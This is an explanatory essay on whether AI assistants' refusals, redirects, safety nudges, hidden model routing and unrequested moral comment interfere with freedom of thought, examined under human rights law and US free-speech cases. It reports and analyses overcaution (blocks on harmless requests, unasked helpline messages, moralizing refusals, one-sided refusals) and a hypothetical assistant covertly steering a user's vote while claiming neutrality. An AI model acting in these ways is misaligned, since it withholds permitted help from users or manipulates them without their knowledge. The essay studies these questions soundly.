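# Do AI refusals and safety nudges interfere with users' freedom of thought?

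## What do assistants do when they refuse, redirect or nudge, and what is the complaint?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language, but the companies that build them limit what they will do. An assistant may decline to explain how to make a bomb, offer a crisis line in place of an answer, attach a warning to medical information, or comment on the ethics of what the user plans to do. Critics object that this affects what people think, as well as what they can do with the product. Some appeal to freedom of thought, the human right to think without interference, which Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects. The related idea of mental integrity is protection against significant interference with a person's mind without their consent. Opponents of this complaint reply that a refusal only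 withholds help.

Both sides tend to argue about "refusals" or "guardrails" in general, and those words cover conduct that differs a good deal.

### What a user meets

The simplest refusal is a single line that gives no reason. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public rules for how the models behind ChatGPT should behave, gives "Sorry, I can't help with that" as the right reply when a user asks how to grow a tiny sample of a dangerous pathogen into a larger one.

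Other refusals come with a reason. Under the same rules, an assistant asked for the steps to make a remotely detonated bomb should say that it doesn't give weapons instructions because they could cause real harm. It should then redirect the user by offering a safer alternative to what they asked for, such as a general explanation of remote activation in robotics or consumer electronics.

An assistant can give a partial answer instead of refusing outright. Someone who asks about making methamphetamine can get an overview of the drug's chemistry and dangers, without quantities, temperatures or times. OpenAI calls this approach "safe completion", and *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes it as refusing the unsafe parts of a request and answering the rest with caution.

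An assistant can also redirect a user instead of answering, without openly refusing. In one example in OpenAI's Model Spec, a user who has lost a job and cannot pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. OpenAI wants the model to express concern and suggest a crisis helpline, and it counts naming a hardware store as a violation, even if the model expresses sympathy first. A user who sent the same message but needed the rope to move house would presumably get the same reply.

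Safety nudges use suggestions and reminders to try to change what the user does, while leaving every option open. When a user asks whether to buy a company's shares, the assistant suggests consulting a licensed professional. In long conversations, the interface may interrupt with a reminder to take a break. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026) describes and criticises this practice.

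Assistants can also add moral comment that the user did not request, which OpenAI's Model Spec treats as a fault. If a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write one, and a reply that opens with ethical questions about the tobacco trade breaks the rules. Value-laden framing, which presents a contested judgement as part of an answer, can be harder to notice than a lecture. If a user asks whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder, the Model Spec also treats a reply that lists only the reasons for adopting as a violation.

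The least visible practice is switching models in the middle of a conversation. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a router that can pass a message on a sensitive or emotional topic to a different model. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch happens message by message and that ChatGPT will name the active model when asked. The technology news site The Decoder reported that users got no notice of the switch and that the replacement was stricter. A month later, OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) gave signs of acute distress as an example of a trigger. Since then the company has added "safety summaries", short notes on earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can carry from one conversation into another for a limited time. OpenAI reserves them for rare, serious risks, but a request that looks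 ordinary may now get a cautious answer because of something the user wrote on another day.

### Where the conduct comes from

Most refusals come from training. *Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) describes the two usual steps. Developers first show the model example prompts with good replies. Then people or other models rank pairs of replies to the same prompt, and the model is adjusted towards the kind that ranks higher. The model learns a tendency to decline certain requests, and it can wrongly decline a harmless request that resembles a harmful one.

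That training aims to make models follow written instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither users nor the businesses building on a model can override, from defaults, which they can. The ban on help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is a hard rule. Neutrality on contested questions is a default, so a user can ask for a one-sided speech. OpenAI concedes that its models do not fully follow the Model Spec, because training lags behind the rules, sometimes produces behaviour that conflicts with them, and cannot cover every situation.

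Some systems operate separately from the model, including the router and the filters that block a request outright. El Touny may have encountered one of these systems when she asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise a published article and a think-tank report on the use of AI in the Gaza war. Copilot declined, citing "blocked content". She reads this as a block that the developer imposed on the whole system, but she could not confirm this.

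Most users see only the reply and cannot tell whether a rule, a filter or a quirk of training produced it. A critic may therefore mistake unintended behavior for a policy, or the reverse.

### The forms a refusal takes

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) gives the most detailed description of how assistants word their refusals. Its taxonomy is based on linguists' work on how people turn each other down. It classifies replies by whether the model did all, part or none of the task, what reason it gave if it did none, and how it phrased the refusal, including any apology, criticism or alternative. The researchers put 200 harmful prompts to 16 models. About three-quarters of the replies were refusals, and these gave four kinds of reason.

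| Reason given | Typical wording | Share of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None (bare) | "I can't help with that." | 23% |
| Lack of ability | "I don't have emotions or personal desires." | 1% |
| The company's rules | "My guidelines won't allow me to discuss that." | 6% |
| Ethics, harm or law | "Promoting violence is unsafe and unethical." | 70% |

The difference between the last two rows matters for the complaint because an appeal to ethics faults the request, and so the person who made it, while an appeal to guidelines attributes the limit to the company. Models vary widely in how they refuse. 92% of the refusals by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, were bare, while Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026, gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals.

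Nine in ten refusals were explicit, and the rest left the user to infer that the model had not done the task. More than half of all refusals offered help with something else, and 39% supplied an alternative. Over 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models of early 2024 included an apology, compared with between 0 and 4% two years later. Even when the request concerned suicide or self-harm, around 40% of refusals presented the request as wrong. Li and colleagues ask whether recent training has encouraged "a stance of moral superiority over users".

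However, the study's prompts were harmful by design, so its figures show how models refuse when they have grounds to, not how often they rebuke people who ask ordinary questions. The study also examined only the models' words, not how anyone reacted to them.

### Four claims in one complaint

People who say that assistants interfere with thinking are making at least four different claims, and few of them make all four.

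One complaint is that refusals close off thoughts. In Techdirt's *Creativity, Freedom Of Speech & Freedom Of Thought*, policy consultant Caroline De Cock compares a private exchange with a chatbot to jotting in a notebook, and argues that a chatbot which will not engage with a topic "effectively limits your ability to think freely". FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, similarly warns against cutting off access to challenging ideas. Bye and Kuhlmann make a stronger claim. They argue that some users rely on an assistant so heavily to work through ideas that it forms part of their thinking, and that for these users constraints on it may amount to "interventions in cognition". They appeal to cognitive liberty, a right to control one's own mental processes. However, they are criticising design that discourages long, personal conversations, which is a different matter from refusing to provide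 a weapons recipe.

Susie Alegre, a human rights lawyer who wrote the book *Freedom to Think*, partly supports this claim. She told Index on Censorship that freedom of information is vital to freedom of thought (*The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible*, 2025). But she was discussing propaganda and the difficulty of finding unfiltered information, and she did not say that a refusal violates the right to freedom of thought.

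Another claim is that selective refusals tilt users' thinking, because the assistant helps with one view and declines to help with its rival. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt, of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, tested six chatbots in early 2024. All of them refused to write posts against transgender women competing in women's tournaments, and most wrote posts in favour. That result is now dated, and The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* (2025) notes that some models had become more open by April 2025. In July 2026 *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech*, from the Oversight Board that Meta set up to review its content decisions, reported that models were more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise repressive regimes. Critics worry partly because a user who only ever asks for one side will not notice the imbalance.

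Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt wrote in 2024 about free expression and access to information. De Cock applied their findings to freedom of thought, and Calvet-Bademunt has since made that connection himself in Index on Censorship.

Some critics say assistants slip values into their framing through what they add, leave out or emphasise. Li and colleagues make this complaint about the moral tone of refusals. El Touny makes it about training in general, because a model's idea of acceptable behaviour will mirror the outlook of the people who trained it. OpenAI partly accepts the complaint. Its rules forbid the assistant from steering users in pursuit of an agenda, including by emphasising selectively, omitting viewpoints or refusing to engage with controversial topics.

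The final complaint is that nudges treat adults as incapable. This is a charge of paternalism, or influencing people for their own good, and it can hold even if nobody's opinions change, since someone may ignore a break reminder and still resent it. Bye and Kuhlmann accept that the harms behind such measures are real, but object that institutions have reversed the normal presumption that a user is competent, and have done so for everyone at once, without looking at individuals. When ChatGPT's router appeared, one subscriber quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* wrote that "adults deserve to choose the model". *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that users studied in the setting of mental health support described feeling misjudged as risky, insulted and watched. FIRE's *The case for treating adults as adults* is often close to this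 position, but it argues against lawsuits and regulation. FIRE warns that if the suits succeed, companies will have to treat every adult "as if they are on suicide watch".

These claims can conflict. De Cock wants chatbots to add context and encourage critical thinking where they now refuse. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) raises the concern that overprotective systems will erode people's right to shape their own minds, and it also favors warnings over blocks. Someone who objects to nudges would see both remedies as more nudging.

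### The opposing view

The opposing view is that an assistant that refuses is only declining to help. Users keep their beliefs and their ability to reason, and can still read a book, run a search or ask another assistant. A reader commenting on De Cock's article added that companies have free speech too, including the freedom to choose what their products will say, and that anyone dissatisfied can run an open model and adjust it as they like.

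Some critics concede much of this. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt write that AI providers generally have the right to adopt restrictive policies and that users have considerable control over what a chatbot shows them. But they add that a few companies hold so much of the market that their choices still affect access to information. El Touny calls refusal of malicious requests necessary. After Copilot refused to provide her summaries, she got them without difficulty from ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, as the opposing view would predict. She asks in response what happens to a person whose country or employer provides only Copilot.

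The argument is about declining to help, so it applies less to an assistant that goes further by volunteering a moral judgement or picking facts to favour one side.

### Five cases

Five invented cases keep the claims apart.

- In the weapon refusal, a user asks for instructions for making a nerve agent. The assistant openly declines and explains that it does not help with chemical weapons.
- In the one-sided flyer refusal, a user asks for a flyer calling people to a protest against one government, and the assistant declines. It writes the same flyer against another government without objection.
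- In the helpline message, a user is writing about grief for a parent and gives no sign of being in danger. The assistant inserts a message with the number of a crisis line.
- In the moral comment, a user asks what the law allows on assisted dying and gets an accurate answer. The assistant then adds its own judgement on whether the practice is right, which nobody asked for.
- In the hidden persuasion, a user asks for a neutral comparison of two candidates in an election. The assistant claims to be neutral while it selects and arranges its points to win the user over to one of them.

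Of these examples, OpenAI's written rules call for only the weapon refusal. AP's *AI Chatbots at Risk of Spreading Government Restrictions on Speech* (2026) reports a real case similar to the flyer example, in which Anthropic's Claude would write a pamphlet critical of Donald Trump or King Charles III but declined to do the same for Thailand's king or China's leader. OpenAI's rules, which do not bind Anthropic, require the same standards across similar situations. They reserve the suicide-prevention response for a credible risk to the user's safety, and OpenAI says it wants to avoid overreacting in ordinary conversations. Under the rules, the model should set out laws, norms and differing views on euthanasia without taking a stance. The hidden persuasion involves no refusal, but it breaks OpenAI's rule against having an agenda.

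## What does the legal right to freedom of thought protect against?

The assistant's behavior in four of the five cases would break OpenAI's rules, but an assistant can break a company's rules without violating anyone's human rights. The legal complaint rests mainly on Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966. The article begins, "Everyone shall have the right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion." The rest of it is mostly about religion and doesn't use the word "thought" again. People may have or adopt a religion or belief and practise it, nobody may coerce them in that choice, and states must respect parents' wishes for their children's religious and moral education.

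Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights is similar. In both treaties, the clause that permits limits applies only to the freedom to manifest a religion or beliefs. O'Callaghan, Cronin and colleagues (2023), in *The right to freedom of thought*, infer from that wording that unexpressed thought has absolute protection. This is now the dominant view among scholars.

### An absolute right with almost no cases

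An absolute right allows no exceptions. Under Article 19 of the Covenant, a state may restrict speech if the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary to protect, for example, other people's reputations, public order or public health. It may not restrict thought on any of these grounds, and Article 4 bars it from suspending freedom of thought even in a national emergency. Lawyers call the inner sphere of thought the forum internum and the outer sphere of speech and conduct the forum externum.

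The law can limit speech because speech can defame people or incite violence, while a thought that stays in someone's head does neither. The drafters also worried about indirect pressure on thought. René Cassin of France, who helped draft the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, argued that inner freedom needed explicit protection because its opposite was an obligation to profess beliefs one did not hold. The American Convention on Human Rights, however, protects thought and expression together and apparently allows limits on both.

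Courts have done little to clarify the right. In *Freedom of thought*, Ahmed Shaheed (2021), writing as UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, found only one possible case in which the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, had considered it. In two other cases, the Committee found a violation of freedom of expression and saw no need to discuss freedom of thought. The European Court of Human Rights has also avoided the issue.

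One reason is that other rights usually cover such cases. A prisoner whose interrogators break him mentally can rely on the ban on torture, and someone whose diary the police read can rely on the right to privacy. It is also hard to prove what has happened in a person's mind. Aswad (2020), in *Losing the Freedom to Be Human*, found that the neighbouring right to hold opinions without interference, in Article 19(1), has also received little attention. She suggests that lawyers assumed no state could reach people's inner thoughts. She concludes that this right covers forced disclosure of opinions, penalties for them and manipulation in forming them, so a user who complains that an AI steers their political views might invoke it too.

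### What the right might contain

Shaheed's report was the UN's first substantive treatment of the right since 1948. A Special Rapporteur is an independent expert whose reports interpret the law without binding anyone, and Shaheed presented his account as a contribution to a debate. He proposed that the right has four possible attributes:

- People need not reveal their thoughts.
- Nobody may punish them for their thoughts, real or inferred.
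- Nobody may alter their thoughts by impermissible means.
- States should create an environment that enables free thought.

The bans on forced disclosure and on punishment have some bearing on AI assistants. An assistant that scans messages for signs of suicidal intent infers a state of mind. It may also refuse a request because of what it guesses the user intends, and Shaheed writes that punishing people for their thoughts may violate the right whether or not those thoughts were guessed correctly. But the user chose to write the messages, so nobody forced the disclosure. Refusing one request is also much milder than the sanctions Shaheed discusses, which include imprisonment. The complaint about refusals and nudges therefore depends mostly on the ban on impermissible alteration and the duty to create an enabling environment.

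Alteration is the harder idea, because people change each other's minds all the time. Shaheed mentions parents who coax children to eat well, advertisers, and governments that use nudges to encourage organ donation. He says such influence may not often raise human rights concerns, but describes three kinds of alteration that could violate the right.

Coercion uses force or a threat to make people act against their will. The Human Rights Committee has counted threats of violence or criminal punishment as coercive, along with restrictions on education, medical care, employment or participation in public life. Modification changes thoughts by acting directly on brain chemistry or function without free and informed consent, as forced medication might. Manipulation takes control of a person's psychology, often by exploiting an imbalance of power.

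The Covenant's drafters reasoned that coercion "should not be construed as applying to moral or intellectual persuasion". One organisation that made a submission to Shaheed observed that the right does not shield individuals from the thoughts of others. Shaheed says the boundary between persuasion and manipulation has to be settled case by case, and paragraph 36 of his report lists four factors that could help.

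- Consent: did the person agree to the practice, openly or tacitly, and was the agreement free and informed?
- Concealment: would a reasonable person notice the intended influence? When a platform moderates content, does it clearly tell users when and why it removed or displayed something?
- Unequal power: does the stronger party use its power "to promote a certain narrative to the exclusion of others"? Is that use limited, transparent and consistent, and can the recipient readily change or appeal it?
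- Harm: does the influence aim at harm or cause it?

Some commentators treat harm as the defining feature of manipulation. Others say it only makes matters worse, because an influence that undermines rational decision-making may impair freedom of thought even when most people share its goal. On that view, a company could not defend hidden steering by saying it was for the user's safety. Shaheed adds that the list of factors is open-ended and that the weight of each can change. For example, unequal power might matter most when a platform filters what children see, while influence by parents might become impermissible only if it does harm.

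### The five cases under these tests

Shaheed wrote before ChatGPT existed, so his tests can be applied to AI assistants only by analogy. Applying them also means setting aside for now whether the right binds companies.

None of the five cases involves coercion. The one-sided flyer refusal comes closest, since a protest is a form of participation in public life. But the Committee was concerned with restrictions that pressure people to adopt or give up a belief, and a user who is refused a flyer keeps their opinion and can write the flyer without help. No case involves modification either, because the assistant affects the user only through words on a screen, so manipulation is the only category left to consider.

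| Case | Did the user agree? | Is the influence hidden? | Does unequal power favour one view? | Does it harm the user's judgement? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon refusal | There is little influence to agree to | No | No | No | No violation |
| One-sided flyer refusal | No | The refusal is open, but the double standard is hidden | Yes | Little, unless the practice is widespread | Unlikely to be a violation on its own |
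| Helpline message | No | No | No | Little | No violation |
| Moral comment | No | No | To some extent | Little | No violation |
| Hidden persuasion | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably impermissible manipulation |

The user cannot appeal the weapon refusal, which counts against it under the power factor, but the refusal is open and is not an attempt to change what the user believes. The user loses only information. *Rethinking the Right to Freedom of Thought* (Ligthart, Bublitz and colleagues, 2022) accepts that people need to hear from others to think freely, so censoring a speaker can affect the listeners' thought. It still places such disputes generally under freedom of expression, because Article 19 deals specifically with receiving and imparting information. That right permits limits for public safety, and instructions for a nerve agent are a very strong case for one.

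The one-sided flyer refusal is more troubling. Because the double standard is hidden, it does badly on Shaheed's questions about telling users why content is missing, about consistency and about favouring one narrative. But this user already has a view and wants help spreading it, so the refusal again directly limits expression rather than thought. The better argument from freedom of thought is about the effect on other people. Shaheed reports concerns that technology companies which selectively display or omit information may distort the information environment in ways that manipulate thought. One missing flyer would not have that effect, but the same double standard could if it were repeated across millions of conversations, particularly if users relied on assistants to learn about the governments in question.

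The helpline message is unwanted and misjudged, but the grieving user can plainly see it and skip it. It resembles the everyday nudges that Shaheed says seldom raise human rights concerns. A user may reasonably find it insulting, but the right to freedom of thought does not protect people from insults.

The moral comment comes closest to what the drafters meant to leave out, because an openly stated opinion about assisted dying is moral persuasion, however unwelcome. One company's opinion reaching a very large number of people is a concern under the power factor, but the user can see the opinion and reject it. The assessment could change if the user is seriously ill, as someone who asks about assisted dying may be. In *Kokkinakis v Greece* (1993), a case about a man who tried to convert a neighbour, the European Court of Human Rights counted "exerting improper pressure on people in distress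 or in need" among improper ways of spreading a belief. A single remark is not that kind of pressure, but repeatedly returning to the point with a dying patient might be.

Only the hidden persuasion fails on all four factors. The user agreed to a neutral comparison and received something else. A reasonable person would not notice the steering, since the assistant claims to be neutral, and the aim is to change the user's vote without their knowledge. Shaheed cites five experiments in the United States and India which found that the order of search results could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20 per cent or more. He also reports that the Constitutional Court of Spain ruled that political microtargeting, the use of personal data to tailor what each voter sees, threatened the constitutional principle of "ideological freedom". Scholars read that principle as a mixture of freedom of thought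 and freedom of opinion. The ruling is not about chatbots, and a court would still have to adopt Shaheed's factors, but there is no comparable support for treating an open refusal as a violation.

### How broad can an absolute right be?

These verdicts assume a fairly narrow right, and scholars disagree about whether it should be narrow. Part of the dispute is about what counts as thought. Ligthart and colleagues describe several restrictive readings. The legal scholar Partsch limits thought to political and social thought. De Jong includes views that have a major impact on how a person lives, such as philosophical or scientific ones. Evans equates thought with conscience, arguing that an absolute right covering every kind of thought might ban advertising outright. The Human Rights Committee reads the right broadly, as covering thought "on all matters".

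Whether an AI assistant violates the right depends much more on what counts as interference than on what counts as thought. The hidden persuasion is aimed at a vote, and the European Court of Human Rights has accepted that "thoughts" could include an intention to vote for a particular party. The moral comment concerns a matter of conscience. Both subjects would fall within some of the narrow definitions of thought.

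A broad reading of interference could restrict other people's speech. O'Callaghan and colleagues point out that the right to be free from impermissible influence is absolute, so it always wins when it clashes with another person's right to speak. If that right prohibited the moral comment, it could also prohibit a newspaper column or a sermon. People need to hear one another to think, so such a right could damage the freedom it was meant to protect. O'Callaghan and colleagues call absolute rights potentially "blunt instruments" and think this may explain why courts define them so carefully.

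Critics of the narrow reading reply that it catches only crude methods that few people now use. O'Callaghan and colleagues, who see the force of both arguments, give the example of subliminal messages, which nearly everyone agrees are wrong but hardly anyone uses. Much of the online economy relies instead on psychological research into irrational habits that people are often unaware of. They argue that the urgent task is to decide which messages count as manipulative even though people consciously see or hear them. The hidden persuasion is this sort of case, because the user reads every word of it.

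One solution is to set a threshold of seriousness, as courts already do for the absolute ban on torture and ill-treatment. Ligthart and colleagues suggest that the same could work for thought, with lesser interferences left to the right to mental integrity, which usually allows exceptions. They would consider how important the affected mental state is, how avoidable the interference is, how much it changes that state and how long the effects last. The helpline message would fall well below such a threshold. The hidden persuasion has a fair chance of reaching it, because political preferences are important and people cannot avoid an influence they have not noticed, though a single conversation may not change much.

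Another way is to keep the right broad and write in exceptions. Bublitz, one of the co-authors, has proposed allowing some interventions for a person's own good, with psychiatric treatment in mind. Among other conditions, the person must be unable to make the decision, the aim must be to restore their ability to think, no less invasive means may be available, and the intervention must not be an attempt to instil moral or political values. A grieving adult can decide whether to read about a crisis line, so if an assistant's helpline message counted as an interference, the exception would not excuse it. The exception also would not excuse the same message to a competent adult who really was in danger. A reading of the right that forbids both messages is too broad, which is a good reason to leave out influences that people can easily ignore.

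The strength of that reason depends on what the right is for. Ligthart and colleagues observe that if the right exists to protect people's control over their own thoughts, it doesn't cover mild nudges, because a person who can easily resist a nudge keeps control. If it exists to protect well-being or to ensure respect for people as rational beings, it might cover even an easily resisted nudge that reliably makes people worse off or weakens their capacity to reason. On these two accounts, it is less certain that the helpline message falls outside the right, and it would become doubtful if evidence showed that such messages regularly left people worse off.

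### Thought as an activity

The strongest legal material for critics of refusals is *Think Again* (2025), a policy brief on AI from ODIHR, the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. The brief warns that treating freedom of thought purely as a matter of the forum internum makes thought seem passive, and it instead describes thought as "an activity itself that should be allowed to proceed unhindered".

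Shaheed's three kinds of alteration all change what a person thinks. If the right also protects the activity of thinking, someone could interfere with it by obstructing that activity, without changing any beliefs. This is similar to De Cock's complaint about chatbots that will not engage with a topic. The similarity would be stronger if a chatbot could be part of a person's thinking, as some philosophers say a notebook can.

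Taken literally, though, "unhindered" is too broad, because a library that closes at six and a colleague who is too busy to talk both hinder thought. ODIHR would need to explain which hindrances count, and it does not. It also does not apply the remark to refusals, though it briefly mentions concerns about censorship by DeepSeek, a Chinese model.

Most of ODIHR's worries about generative AI support more safeguards rather than fewer. It is concerned that chatbots present convincing falsehoods, that their standard answers crowd out less common voices, and that people who rely on them may lose critical thinking skills. It warns of companion chatbots that encourage unhealthy behaviour or even suicide, and calls for urgent regulation, including bans on some uses. It also criticises social media companies for cutting back on moderation. ODIHR is therefore unlikely to regard a crisis message as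 a threat to freedom of thought, although its concern about standard answers could apply to an assistant whose replies covertly promote its maker's values.

### The duty to create an enabling environment

If refusals raise an issue under Article 18, it may be through the duty to create an enabling environment, which requires states to act as well as to refrain from interfering. Shaheed presents this duty tentatively and says that what it would involve is uncertain. The best support for it concerns access to information. In *Toktakunov v. Kyrgyzstan*, a case about death penalty statistics, the Human Rights Committee held that the "right to freedom of thought and expression" includes access to information held by the state. A former judge of the European Court of Human Rights has argued that people who lack necessary information cannot think freely.

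However, some people Shaheed consulted feared giving states the power to define ideal conditions for thought. A government could use such a duty to justify propaganda or media control. The same danger would arise if a government, in the name of free thought, told AI companies which topics their assistants must discuss and how.

ODIHR is more confident that the duty exists. It recommends that states require human rights impact assessments for AI and develop ways to include freedom of thought in them. It also recommends that states protect independent media and teach people to think critically in a world of AI. It does not recommend a right to an answer from a chatbot. Ligthart and colleagues leave open whether the duty has a place in the law, but suggest that it could include measures against a heavily one-sided media landscape, perhaps one that algorithms and monopolies have produced.

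On that understanding, freedom of thought depends on the range of sources a person can reach. An assistant that refuses to write a flyer against one government does little damage if other assistants will write it. The damage would be greater if all the leading assistants refused, or if people could use only one of them, as in El Touny's example of employees whose employer provides only Copilot. The state would then have a duty to keep alternatives available, but the user would not gain a right to that particular flyer.

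### Attempts to settle the test

Shaheed encouraged UN human rights bodies to clarify the right, including through a general comment, a document in which the Human Rights Committee interprets the Covenant. In 2023 O'Callaghan and colleagues found it hard to say whether there was any interest in producing one. In 2025 ODIHR still recommended that states press for clarification, for example by requesting a general comment.

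ODIHR also describes a test that Alegre and Aaron Shull proposed in 2024 for such a comment. They would add to Shaheed's factors the scale of a practice, how long and how intensely people are exposed to it, and whether those affected know about it and can understand its effects. They also ask whether it is designed to bypass reason or targets particular weaknesses, and whether people can say no in practice.

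The one-sided flyer refusal would be harder to defend if the double standard were common. The helpline message would still be easy to defend, because a user who cannot switch such messages off can at least ignore them. A voter who believes that a comparison is neutral, however, has no reason to resist its influence.

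## Does the right bind AI companies, and which other laws apply?

The voter in the hidden persuasion case has a complaint against a company, but the Covenant binds only states. Under Article 2, each state must respect the Covenant's rights and ensure them for everyone in its territory and jurisdiction. The Human Rights Committee said in General Comment 31 (2004) that these duties have no direct effect between private parties. A user can complain to the Committee about a state that has accepted its complaints procedure, but not about a company such as OpenAI or Google.

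States' duty to "ensure" rights still affects companies. The Committee added that states must protect people from private actors who would impair their rights, so a state could breach Article 18 by failing to act while companies secretly steered voters. States normally meet this duty by passing laws that bind companies. No worldwide law of this kind exists for AI. In 2025 ODIHR found only non-binding global documents and some regional rules, such as the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which binds the states that ratify it.

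The Covenant also has little direct force in China and the United States, where most of the leading assistants are built. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it. The United States ratified it in 1992 with a declaration that its main articles are not self-executing, which means American courts will not enforce them without further legislation.

### The responsibility to respect rights

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, apply to companies everywhere but are not a treaty. Under them, a company should respect human rights even where the local state does not. It should look for ways its products might harm people's rights, prevent or repair that harm, and be open about the results. These checks should be more thorough when the risk is more severe. For the one-sided flyer refusal, this would mean testing whether the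 assistant treats requests about different governments alike, correcting any double standard, and publishing the findings.

Amnesty International's *Violations in the Shell* (2026) argues that generative AI companies have generally fallen short of this responsibility. On freedom of thought, it argues that predictive suggestions can interrupt people as they write and lead them to change their views, which Amnesty believes "may constitute coercion under Article 18". It says repeated exposure to biased or synthetic content can also shape beliefs without people noticing, which it classes as manipulation. Amnesty adds that users tend to trust larger systems more than they should. It also objects to companies' reliance on usage policies, which leave users responsible for the consequences of developers' design choices.

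The coercion claim is weak because a suggested phrase carries no threat and a writer can ignore it. Manipulation is a better description. But Amnesty treats a malicious actor's use of unequal power as important in identifying manipulation, and a bias from a model's training data may involve no such actor.

The companies replied with a different objection, that they already have suitable policies. OpenAI told Amnesty in April 2026 that its Model Spec, usage policies and supplier code set human rights standards and forbid uses of its products that interfere with human rights. Meta cited its commitment to the Guiding Principles and said it lacked the time to answer each part of the analysis. Amnesty did not verify OpenAI's claims and said they did not directly affect its findings. Amnesty has the stronger position here, because a written policy is evidence of what a company intends, while the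 Guiding Principles also cover what its products do, and OpenAI concedes that its models do not fully follow the Model Spec.

Amnesty's argument about freedom of thought concerns what assistants write. Amnesty treats DeepSeek's censorship of subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown as a threat to freedom of expression and the right to seek information instead.

### Refusals and the right to information

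Article 19 of the Covenant protects the freedom "to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds". A refusal falls under Article 19 more easily than under Article 18, because nobody has to show that the refusal changed what the user thinks.

States may limit this right, but a restriction must pass every part of a test:

- **Law.** The restriction must have a basis in law, and the law must be clear enough for people to know what it forbids.
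- **Aim.** It must serve one of the aims that Article 19 lists, which are the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health and public morals.
- **Necessity.** It must be necessary for that aim and proportionate to it. In General Comment 34 (2011), the Human Rights Committee asks for the least intrusive measure that would work.

A law that told AI companies to refuse instructions for making nerve agents would pass. Its aim is public safety, it can define the forbidden material precisely, and no milder measure would work once someone has the instructions. A law that banned all discussion of how nerve agents affect the body would fail on necessity, because doctors and students need that information. A law against flyers criticising a king would be hard to justify on its aim as well as on necessity. A government might claim to be protecting public order or the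 king's reputation, but the Committee considers heads of state legitimately open to criticism.

A company's own rule cannot pass the test as written, because the rule is not law. Amnesty still asks companies to base their moderation rules on human rights law. The test's questions about aim and necessity apply well to companies, and a clear published rule can take the place of a statute.

### A company's own First Amendment rights

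In the United States, by contrast, the First Amendment restrains the government, so a private company does not violate it by refusing a request. The amendment may even protect the refusal. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to carry as the platform's own expression. If an assistant's refusals are similar choices, a law requiring the assistant to write the one-sided flyer could violate the developer's First Amendment rights.

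An August 2026 ruling on a Californian law about social media feeds supports the same conclusion. According to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), a federal court in San Jose held that the Constitution protects a platform's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it. Techdirt thinks the distinction is badly wrong. If other courts applied it to AI assistants, refusals would have stronger protection than answers.

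However, an assistant generates its own text instead of showing posts that people wrote, as a feed does. In *Moody*, Justice Barrett questioned whether the choices of an algorithm built on a large language model reflect the editorial judgement that the First Amendment protects.

### Is a chatbot's output speech?

The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, who was fourteen, killed himself after months of intimate exchanges with a companion chatbot, and his mother sued the company that made it. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims because its users had a right to receive the chatbot's output.

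In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, accepted half of this argument. She let the company rely on its users' rights, as earlier courts had let a beer seller rely on its customers' rights. But she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage. The company had compared its chatbot to video games and social media, which do receive protection. She replied that the company had to show how they were alike, and that it had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. The case settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her ruling.

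Another ruling from the same month, *Walters v. OpenAI*, also left open whether AI output is speech. A radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely described him as an embezzler, and a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI under ordinary defamation law, including the constitutional rule that makes it hard for public figures to win. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* reported in July 2026 that courts had still given no definitive guidance. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* covers a continuing dispute over a mass shooting at Florida State University. It reports that the plaintiff, who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, wants the court to reject OpenAI's First Amendment defence.

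Those who deny that AI output is speech point out that a language model predicts likely words and does not mean anything by them. Others think it is speech and worry about what governments could do if it were unprotected. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that protecting AI output is clearly better than letting the government decide what it may contain. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* quotes a similar warning that, without protection, a government could allow chatbots to recognise only two genders. AEI's *suicides settlements and unresolved chatbot issues* favours protection but acknowledges that full protection would probably defeat most injury claims against chatbot makers.

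In *The Listener's First Amendment*, Dobson Santiago (2026) tries to avoid the puzzle by starting from the reader's rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver "communist political propaganda" from abroad. The foreign governments that sent it had doubtful claims of their own, but the addressees had a right to receive it. A chatbot user could have the same right even if the chatbot has none. To keep this right from blocking all regulation, Dobson Santiago would protect the ideas a chatbot expresses but not its design, such as a lack of age checks. He admits the line is hard to draw when the alleged defect is that the chatbot generates manipulative language.

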